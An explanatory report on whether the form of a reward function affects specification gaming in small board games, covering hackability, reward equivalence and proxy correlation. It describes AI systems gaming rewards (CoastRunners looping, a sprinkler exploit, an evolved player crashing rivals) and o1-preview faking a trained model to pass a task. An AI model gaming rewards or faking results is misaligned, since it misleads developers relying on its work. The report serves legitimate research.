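# Does the form of a reward function change the risk of specification gaming in small games?

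## What are a reward function, a proxy and specification gaming?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring larger numbers. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. It can take several forms: a single score at the end of a task, a score with extra points for progress along the way, or a model fitted to examples or to people's judgments. Agents sometimes learn to collect a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Small games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are useful for testing whether the form of the reward changes how often this happens, because an experimenter can keep almost everything else constant.

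### Tic-tac-toe as a learning problem

For an agent playing X in noughts and crosses, a *state* is the situation in which it has to choose, described by what each of the nine cells holds. An *action* is a move, so the agent has nine to choose from on an empty board and fewer later on. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and learning means changing that rule. The rule may involve chance. For example, on an empty board the agent might take the centre seven times in ten and a corner otherwise.

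The *reward* is the number that arrives after each action. For a board game the usual choice is 0 on every move until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One complete game is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

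Here $r_t$ is the reward after the agent's move number $t$, counting from zero, and $T$ is the number of its last move. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a win is worth 1 whenever it comes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win on the agent's third move is worth 0.81 and a win on its fifth about 0.66, so the agent has a reason to win quickly and to delay a loss. The return from a single game depends partly on luck and on the opponent, so the agent tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over many games.

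The O player's replies are part of the agent's environment, as dice rolls would be, so the best policy depends on how that player plays. If the opponent keeps missing a particular trap, setting it may give the highest expected return, even when a careful player could exploit the move. Against a flawless opponent, no policy does better than a draw.

In *self-play*, an agent plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reprints an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind describes this process in the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Over 40 days of training, the program rediscovered the standard corner openings of human players, then replaced some of them with its own.

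All these board games are *zero-sum*, meaning the two players' rewards add up to zero. A single number therefore describes the result for both players, and in self-play the same reward function can train both, with its sign flipped for one of them.

### The intended objective and the proxy

The *intended objective* is what the designer wants. Researchers often call it the "true" reward when it can be written as a computable number. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on. The two may be identical, and in tic-tac-toe the plain win-draw-loss reward matches the objective very closely. They differ when a designer adds points to speed up learning, or when the objective is hard to write as a formula.

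*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built this split into software. A gridworld is a small board of cells, here at most 10 by 10, on which an agent moves one step at a time. The agent receives rewards from one function, while the experimenters score its behaviour with another, the performance function, which the agent never observes.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that does well on the proxy but fails the intended objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Suppose a designer wants a tic-tac-toe agent to hold out longer against strong opponents, and so gives it 1 point for every mark it places and 1 more for a win, without discounting. A win on the third mark then brings 4 points, while a draw on a full board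 brings 5 if the agent starts, since it places five marks. The agent can therefore earn more by passing up a winning move and steering for a full board, even though the designer still wants it to win.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect racing performance well enough and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still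 scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This clearly shows that the exploit exists. But it involves only one agent in one game, and OpenAI did not train a second agent with a reward for finishing, so we cannot tell from this case how much the form of the reward contributed to the problem.

### Weak play and broken programs

An agent that loses at tic-tac-toe has failed the intended objective, usually because of *weak play*, in which incomplete learning or search lowers the proxy return as well as performance on the intended objective. Suppose the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the opponent has two O's in a line with the third cell open. A half-trained agent puts its X somewhere else, loses and receives −1. More training should fix this, whereas more training on the point-per-mark reward would only make the agent better at avoiding early wins.

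So a poor result on the intended objective is not enough to establish gaming. One also has to look at the proxy return and, where a program can compute perfect play, at which moves lost the game. Leike and colleagues make a related distinction between their environments. They call the problem one of robustness when the visible reward and the hidden performance function are identical, and one of specification when the two differ. They trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to optimise the visible reward quite well, but both did badly on the hidden function in the specification environments. This pattern indicates gaming rather than weak play, but it does not show how common gaming is, because the experimenters designed those environments so that the two functions would differ.

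A real agent can game its reward and also be poor at maximising it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that many known exploits are not the best behaviour available under the proxy, since learning often settles on a policy short of the optimum.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, held by a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Simulated evolution keeps the players that do well and varies them. The network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their internal picture of the board to include the distant cell, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

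Researchers disagree about whether exploiting simulator bugs counts as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues include it. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had made a false assumption about the simulated physics, which they treat as a flaw in the task specification like any other. Lehman and colleagues classify such cases as "unintended debugging", separate from "misspecified fitness functions" (a fitness function serves as the reward in simulated evolution). Dharna and colleagues also separate gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment, but say their categories overlap somewhat.

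This report uses the narrower meaning of specification gaming, which excludes bug exploits, because it better suits a question about the form of the reward. The far-away move won games under the tournament's rules by exploiting a fault in how the other programs handled memory, and writing the score differently would not have fixed that fault.

### Two uses of "reward hacking"

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", and some switch between the terms without comment. The paper by Skalse and colleagues, which gives a formal test for when a proxy can be exploited this way, is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* in the NeurIPS proceedings, but its abstract still uses "reward hacking".

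A more troublesome ambiguity arose with language models. The forum essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena that share the name. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that scores well on the reward function but that the developers did not want reinforced. CoastRunners is an example. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task given to it in words, often after training is over. In the essay's example, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's language model o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failures, the model rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add random noise so that the result would look trained.

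Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation often occur together, because a faulty training reward has reinforced the cheating, but either can occur without the other. A model that flatters its users because its reward favoured flattery has exploited the reward without cheating on any task. Conversely, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites work in which models learned task gaming from training on documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward involved. Diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation therefore requires knowing the reward on which the model trained as well as how it behaves.

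Recent work on language models often uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies the term to agents that exploit weaknesses in how a task is evaluated instead of doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, includes four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the program runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. From here on, unless otherwise stated, "reward hacking" means exploiting a reward during training, which makes it synonymous with specification gaming.

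### Three ways to encode one wish

A designer who wants an agent to win at tic-tac-toe can give it that objective in three *encodings*. A *terminal reward* arrives only when the game ends, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *shaped reward* adds terms for intermediate progress, such as a tenth of a point for two X's in a line with the third cell open, so the agent gets some guidance before it has ever won a game. A *learned reward* comes from a model fitted to data, such as people's judgments of which of two games is better. Krakovna and colleagues write that learned rewards are attractive because it is often easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it. They give examples of gaming under both shaped and learned rewards.

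The labels do not always fit cleanly. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, a bonus on the way to finishing the race. But according to OpenAI, the researchers used the game's own score, which contained no reward for finishing that the targets could supplement. OpenAI also suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but offers no experiment to support this.

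### Why small games

In most applications the intended objective isn't written down. But in tic-tac-toe the rules determine who has won, and in a gridworld the experimenter can write the objective down as a hidden score. Leike and colleagues did this for CoastRunners. In their version, a boat on a small looped track gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The hidden score is the number of clockwise circuits, minus any travel in the other direction. A boat that moves back and forth over one arrow tile collects as much reward as one that goes around the track, but its hidden score doesn't increase. People had to watch the original game to notice this gap, while in the gridworld they can measure it by comparing the reward with the hidden score.

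Learning a small game also takes little compute, so an experimenter can repeat a training run many times to see how much of a result is luck. Leike and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained each agent for a million steps, and repeated this with 20 random seeds. They dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C in particular was unstable. This makes the averages steadier, but they describe only the better runs.

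Some games have exact solutions. Tic-tac-toe has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, board positions, which any computer can check in moments. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. It has about 4.53 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), but James Allen solved it in 1988, and Victor Allis did so independently within weeks.

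*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents a table of the result of perfect play from every position. The program first finds which positions can arise after each number of moves, then works backwards from the full boards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Failing that, it is a draw if at least one move leads to a draw, and otherwise it is a loss. The calculation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the table fills 89.6 GB. Böck used it to confirm that the first player wins by starting in the centre, on the 41st of 42 discs if the loser resists as long as possible.

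A *solver* is a program that computes such exact values. The one that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* uses to evaluate its agents gives both the winner and the number of moves to the end under best play. An experimenter could therefore choose either "win" or "win as fast as possible" as the intended objective and score an agent exactly on it. The solver cannot measure whether an agent meets a goal outside the rules, such as being an opponent that beginners enjoy.

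Results from such simple settings have limits. Leike and colleagues left reward learning out of their suite because it was harder to specify as a gridworld, so their results concern only handwritten rewards. They also present the environments as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves on a 10-by-10 grid is unlikely to behave safely in a far more complicated environment. Good behavior on the grid is much weaker evidence of safety, since a small board may offer no way to exploit the reward.

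## When do two encodings of a reward set the same objective?

Suppose three designers train agents to play draughts. The first gives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second gives 2, 1 and 0, and the third gives 3, 1 and 0, as football leagues do. Without discounting, the first two have set the same objective, because the second scheme only adds 1 to the result of every game. The third has set a different objective, which changes the agent's best choice between a certain draw and a risky line that wins four times in ten and otherwise loses. The risky line averages −0.2 under the first scheme, where a draw gives 0, and 0.8 under the second, where a draw gives 1, so the agent should take the draw under both. Under the third scheme, the risky line averages 1.2 and a draw still gives 1, so the agent should gamble.

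All three are terminal rewards, and "we changed how we represented the reward" could describe either change, so it helps to separate a reward's encoding from its *content*. Two rewards have the same content if and only if they put all policies in the same order by expected return, even if they use different numbers or give reward at different times.

The distinction matters most for an ideal optimiser, an imaginary learner that always finds a policy with the highest expected return. If two rewards rank all policies alike, the same policies are optimal under both, so only a change of content can affect what the ideal optimiser does. Form can affect real learners, because an agent that rarely sees a reward may get stuck in weak play where more frequent rewards would have helped it. But if two encodings have the same content and one of them leads to more gaming, the cause must be the learning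 process.

### Changes that keep the ranking

Some changes to a reward always keep the ranking of policies, and others keep it only under certain conditions.

| Change to the reward | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Stays the same |
| Add a constant at every step, with all episodes equally long | Stays the same |
| Add a constant at every step, with episodes of different lengths | Can change |
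| Add a constant to the final result, without discounting | Stays the same |
| Add a constant to the final result, with discounting and games of different lengths | Can change |
| Move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, keeping its average | Stays the same while the environment does |
| Make a draw worth more or less relative to a win and a loss | Can change |

Discounting makes the value of a nonzero reward depend on when it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a draw under the 1-0-−1 scheme is worth 0 whenever it comes. Under the 2-1-0 scheme, a draw on the agent's tenth move is worth about 0.39 and one on its twentieth about 0.14, so the agent has a reason to reach a draw sooner.

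Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are positive scaling, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, and potential-based shaping, which adds terms for progress that sum over a whole game to an amount that depends only on the starting position. Some entries in the table are special cases. For example, adding 1 to every final result is potential-based shaping when there is no discounting.

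In board games, the proviso about the environment also covers the opponent, who is part of the environment. Suppose an opponent answers a certain move by playing in the corner one time in six. A designer can award 1 point for the move, or 6 points only when the corner reply follows, and the average is the same. If the opponent then starts playing in the corner half the time, the second version averages 3 points and the first still gives 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that two rewards that were equivalent in the old environment can differ by any amount in the new one, for every action whose consequences have changed. In self-play the opponent changes throughout training, so two rewards that are equivalent only against the current opponent may not stay equivalent for long.

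A larger family of changes keeps the same policies best but changes the order of the rest. Suppose a single decision offers one move that wins at once, one that draws and one that loses. Rewards of 1 for the win, −1 for the draw and 0 for the loss keep the winning move best, so an ideal optimiser still plays it. But an agent that has not yet discovered the winning move would learn to lose rather than draw. In their invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order of policies because practical learning algorithms often fail to find the best one.

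Experimenters can use these results to choose an encoding that does not add an unintended gap between the proxy and the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an environment with one deliberate gap. The agent also needs hints about where to go, and the environment provides them through potential-based shaping so that they do not create a second gap.

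### A small penalty for every move

Designers often subtract a small amount from the reward for every move so that the agent doesn't waste time. If every episode has the same number of steps, this lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, provided rewards are discounted, because a constant $c$ at every step adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. The proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the constant as a form of potential-based shaping.

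Board games do end, and at different times. The penalty stops when the game does, so an agent can reduce its total penalty by finishing early, even by losing. Take a penalty of 0.05 per move and no discounting:

- A loss after 10 moves totals −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.
- A draw after 40 moves totals 0 − 2 = −2.

The agent therefore prefers the quick loss, although the designer only wanted it to get on with the game. More generally, if the penalty is $c$, a draw after $D$ moves beats a loss after $L$ moves only when

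$$c\,(D-L) < 1.$$

Here the difference is 30 moves, so any penalty above about 0.033 reverses the order. A slow enough win can also fail to beat the quick loss. A win after 40 moves totals −1 and still beats it, but a win after 60 moves totals −2 and does not.

The same penalty does less harm on a smaller board. In Connect Four, an agent that moves second places 21 discs in a drawn game and at least 3 in a lost one. The difference is at most 18 moves, so a penalty of 0.05 per move leaves every draw above every loss. However, if the program applies the penalty to both players' discs, a draw incurs 42 penalties and the quickest loss only 7, so the loss scores higher, at −1.35 against −2.1. In tic-tac-toe, the agent that moves second places 4 marks in a draw and at least 2 in a loss, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 per move to rank any loss above a draw. Finding a move penalty harmless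 in tic-tac-toe is therefore little evidence that it is harmless in draughts.

Even a penalty too small to put any loss above any draw can give a policy with worse results a higher return. In Connect Four, when only the agent's own discs are penalized, a policy that always draws on a full board has a return of −1.05. A policy that wins 45 percent of its games and loses the rest, always after playing eight discs, averages −0.1 from results and −0.4 from penalties, for a return of −0.5.

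### When is a proxy unhackable?

It would be useful to know which proxies can never go wrong in this way. The 2022 paper on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues gives a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under one reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under another. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

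$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. An agent that trains on an unhackable proxy never lowers its true return by moving to a policy with a higher proxy return. A pair can still be unhackable if two policies have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

A proxy reward is unhackable if it is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning it ranks all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other proxy is unhackable if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any policy that can choose its actions by chance. A proxy that omits or rounds off some details of the true reward must therefore rank some pair of policies in the opposite order, unless it is trivial or still equivalent.

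The draughts example contains a simple version of the proof. Under both the 1-0-−1 and 3-1-0 schemes, always winning is best and always losing is worst. An agent could also toss a weighted coin before the game to decide whether to win or lose. A guaranteed draw is worth as much as a coin that picks the win half the time under 1-0-−1, but only a third of the time under 3-1-0. Any coin in between, such as one that picks the win four times in ten, is therefore worse than the draw under the first scheme and better under the second. Two rewards can avoid such disagreements only if every policy has the same value as the same coin under both, in which case they rank all policies alike.

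That argument needs an agent that can toss a coin once and remember the result. Many agents choose afresh in each state. In a corridor, for example, tossing a coin once means picking left or right and sticking to it, whereas tossing it at every step means wandering back and forth. For such agents Skalse and colleagues use the fact that return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less if there is discounting. Then

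$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is a direction in the same space. The further a policy lies in a reward's direction, the higher its return under that reward.

Two rewards are like two directions on a map. If one is "go north" and the other is "go north-east", a step to the west-north-west takes you further north but less far to the north-east. Any two different directions allow such a step, and if they are exact opposites, every step forward for one is a step back for the other. The proof must also show that there are policies at both ends of the step. There are, because small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move its point in every direction the environment permits. Potential-based shaping avoids such disagreements because it changes the reward only in directions in which no policy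 can move.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we exclude bad policies, which a competent learner should not end up with. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return still has room for small steps in every direction. So does the set of policies that nearly always take one action and occasionally explore, as many agents do during training.

### Which proxies survive with a finite set of policies?

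Suppose the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same state. The points are then isolated, and there may be no bad step from one to another.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and the proxy reward is the number of rooms cleaned. The two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, more than the kitchen alone, so cleaning more rooms is always better and the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1) but less true reward (2.5 against 3). The proxy is the same in both cases, so whether it is hackable depends on the rooms' true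 values.

A reward that leaves out a whole room can also be either hackable or unhackable. If all three rooms are worth 1, a reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks the attic above the other two rooms combined. The paper's rule of thumb is that a designer may omit details as long as, taken together, they don't matter more than any single remaining detail.

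The robot must also be deterministic for the first of these proxies, the room count, to be unhackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are again worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the robot cleans the attic and bedroom with a probability of 0.6 each. It cleans 1.2 rooms on average, for a true value of 1.5. If it always cleans just the kitchen, it cleans 1 room, for a true value of 2. The policy with the higher room count has the lower true value, so the proxy is now hackable, which follows from the main theorem.

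For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent always exists. We can find such a proxy by gradually turning the direction of the true reward towards one that reverses the order of two policies. At some point before the reversal, the two policies tie, and the reward at that point no longer distinguishes them but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This condition is needed because, if there are only two policies and the true reward separates them, a proxy that also separates them either agrees with the true reward completely or contradicts it.

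This can leave very little freedom. Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, a simpler reward can make only one pair of policies tie without making all four equal. The theorem also guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is safe. And in a board game, a deterministic agent can still face chance through its opponent. A cautious policy that always draws and a bold one that wins four games in ten may both be deterministic, so the 3-1-0 scheme can misrank them as before.

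### From a misranked pair to a trained agent

The main theorem shows only that a misranked pair of policies exists, not that a learner will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is enough to make a proxy hackable. They give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy exists in principle, but an agent trained to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it, and missing it does no harm.

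*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also criticises the theorem because knowing that a pair is hackable does not tell us whether the best policy under the proxy is beneficial or harmful. Suppose the draughts opponent falls for a particular trap every time. The 3-1-0 scheme still misranks the certain draw and the gamble, but an ideal optimiser sets the trap and wins every game under either scheme. In tic-tac-toe against a flawless opponent, the misranking disappears because the agent can only draw or lose, and both schemes rank a draw above a loss.

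It seems more useful to ask how much true return an agent could lose because of a misranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards for this purpose. These distances first remove the differences that cannot affect the ranking, then rescale the rewards to a common size, and then compare them. The first two steps are needed because the raw difference between two rewards doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes every number but not the ranking, and two rewards made of tiny numbers can be almost identical yet rank all policies in opposite orders. The STARC distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case *regret*, which is the largest share of the full range of true returns that an agent could lose by moving to a policy that the proxy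 rates at least as highly.

The draughts schemes show why it helps to measure regret as well as test whether a proxy is hackable. This comparison assumes that the agent can reach any mixture of wins, draws and losses. The worst trade under 3-1-0 is to give up a certain draw for a one-in-three chance of winning, with a loss otherwise. That lowers the average result from 0 to −1/3, which is a sixth of the range from −1 to 1. The move penalty of 0.05 can make the agent swap a long draw for a quick loss, which lowers the result by at least half of the range. Both proxies are hackable, but the move penalty is clearly more dangerous. These figures are worst cases over all policies and don't measure how likely a learner is to make either trade.

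Another way to weaken the test is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition particularly strict and applies it only to the proxy's best policy and a reference policy. The proxy then passes if its best policy does no worse than the reference policy.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. They object that unhackability, which they summarise as requiring the proxy to be a multiple of the true reward, is too restrictive to describe the proxies people actually use. Their summary slightly overstates the restriction, since potential-based shaping is also allowed, but the objection still holds. They also want a definition to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example,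 if a designer accidentally flips the sign of the true reward, optimising the flipped reward will lead to terrible behaviour, but they would not call this reward hacking.

Under their definition, a reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. A policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does this.

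One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind. The correlation breaks down when an agent trained on the proxy does something no human driver does. It blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

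Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments. One was a gridworld by Leike and colleagues in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward depends on how many plants are watered, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants look watered. The base policy had a true return of 5.86. Training on the proxy lowered the return to 2.35, while training on the true reward raised it to 8.54. These are medians over five training runs. The researchers chose environments where they expected hacking, so the results show that the definition fits familiar cases but don't measure how often a correlated proxy fails.

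The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the amount by which a new policy's true return exceeds the base policy's, and $\tilde g$ the same for the proxy return. Both returns are scaled as averages per step, and each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If the new policy only does things the base policy sometimes does, then

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

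Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true return must rise by at least half a standard deviation if $\chi^2$ is 1. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the true return may have dropped. A designer can therefore accept an imperfect proxy as long as the agent stays close to the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same definition more pessimistically, training the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

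This definition is much closer than Skalse and colleagues' to what a designer would notice, which is that training made things worse. However, whether an agent counts as hacking depends on the base policy. In the tomato gridworld, an agent that reached 6 after training on the proxy would not count as hacking, although 8.54 was within reach. In Connect Four, an experimenter could find no hacking with a beginner as the base policy, then find plenty with a perfect solver. Under this definition, even an agent that trained briefly on the true reward and still played worse than the solver would count as hacking, although it is just a weak player.

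Encodings are also hard to compare because the correlation is between rewards at individual steps, so it can change when the content does not. Suppose a game has two moves, and the first, A or B, settles the result. The true reward gives 1 on the second move if the agent chose A, while the proxy gives the same 1 immediately. Without discounting, every policy has the same return under both, so an ideal optimiser would treat them identically. But under a base policy that picks A half the time, the two rewards are never nonzero on the same move, and their correlation over the moves of the game is −1/3. The second encoding is therefore not a proxy for the first under the first part of the definition. Comparing total returns over whole games avoids this problem, and an experimenter can compute them in a small board game with a known objective.

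## What does a single score at the end of a game leave open?

Most terminal rewards rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. That ranking does not determine how much risk of losing the agent should accept for a chance to win, or which of two wins it should prefer, such as a quick one or a slow one. The designer decides how the agent handles risk by choosing the numbers for each outcome, often without meaning to.

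### The price of a loss

The choice in the draughts example, between a certain draw and a gamble, has a general form. Suppose the gamble wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses, and write $w$, $d$ and $l$ for the rewards for a win, a draw and a loss. Without discounting, the gamble has the higher expected return when $pw + (1-p)l > d$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{d-l}{w-l}.$$

| Win | Draw | Loss | The agent gambles when $p$ exceeds |
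|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 10/11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a loss is no worse than a draw, so the agent gambles whenever it has any chance of winning. A designer can easily choose such a reward by accident. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs in the AlphaGo family get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This does no harm in Go under the usual rules, because the second player gets 7.5 extra points and the half point prevents draws. In tic-tac-toe, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise makes a draw worth no more than a loss. An agent would then give up a certain draw for a line that wins one time in five and loses the rest. Its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.2, but if the true reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, its true return falls from 0 to −0.6. Specification gaming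 can therefore occur even when the agent gets no reward before the end of the game.

The second row comes from practice. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) notes that programmers often value a loss at −0.5 to encourage learning. Without discounting, this is equivalent to the 3-1-0 football scheme, since subtracting 1 from each football score and halving the result gives 1, 0 and −0.5.

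Sometimes the designer does not know what a draw is worth. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) give the example of a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. The order of these outcomes is obvious, but giving each one a number also sets how many recoveries make up for one death. Until the designer accepts such a rate, we can't say whether an agent that gambles is gaming its reward or doing what the designer wanted.

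Joppen and Fürnkranz try to do without numerical rewards. They start from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program tries many continuations from the current position and favours the actions with the best average result. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually makes progress but sometimes kills the character, and a few deaths can pull the average for jumping below that for standing still. Their ordinal version instead favours the action whose outcomes most often beat those of the alternatives.

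This removes the numbers but still leaves the agent with a fixed attitude to risk. A gamble beats a certain draw exactly when it wins, so an agent following the ordinal rule gambles when $p$ exceeds 1/2, as it would with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Joppen and Fürnkranz accept that their rule would choose a treatment that killed 49 percent of patients and cured the rest. They therefore add a version in which the designer specifies which distinctions matter most. The program can first discard actions significantly more likely to kill, then compare the others on how many patients they cure. So the designer again has to judge how bad a death is.

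If both players were perfect, the best move in a game without chance would depend only on how the possible results rank. But real opponents make mistakes, and real agents cannot calculate everything. Morandin, Gini and Metta (2022) suggest in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* that a game without chance therefore behaves like a game of chance for an agent that can only estimate positions.

### Slack moves

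When several moves all win, a reward of +1 for any win gives the agent no reason to choose the fastest one or the one that gains the most points. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) call the resulting wasteful moves *slack* and warn that they can occasionally erode an advantage enough to change the result. Discounting favours faster wins, but it doesn't favour wins by more points.

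Some moves that look slack are cautious. In Go, two players surround territory with stones, and the player with more points wins. Suppose one move wins by half a point every time, while another wins by 20 points in 99 games out of 100 and loses the other. An agent rewarded only for winning should choose the first move. When the agent is losing, however, Morandin, Gini and Metta show in a theoretical model that it does best by choosing actions that make the final score more variable, because a heavy defeat earns the same reward as a narrow one.

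Slack moves are harmless if the designer only wants wins and the agent still wins. If the designer also cares about the margin, a slack move that is just as safe as a better one shows that the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. Choosing that move isn't gaming in the usual sense, because it earns the agent no extra proxy return. The half-point example is different because its reward ranks the two moves in the opposite order from their average margins.

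Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, tried to count slack moves in 9×9 Go. They compared Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that plays only to win, with SAI, a modified version of Leela Zero that they set to aim for higher scores. Each program played 200 games as White against the same weaker network. Leela Zero won all of its games and SAI won 194. Two strong amateur players examined 20 wins by each program, without knowing which program had played which game. They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3.

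These results fit the explanation, but Leela Zero and SAI differ in more than their objectives. The judges may also have missed some mistakes, since Morandin and colleagues rate even the losing network as stronger than a strong amateur.

### Rewarding points as well as wins

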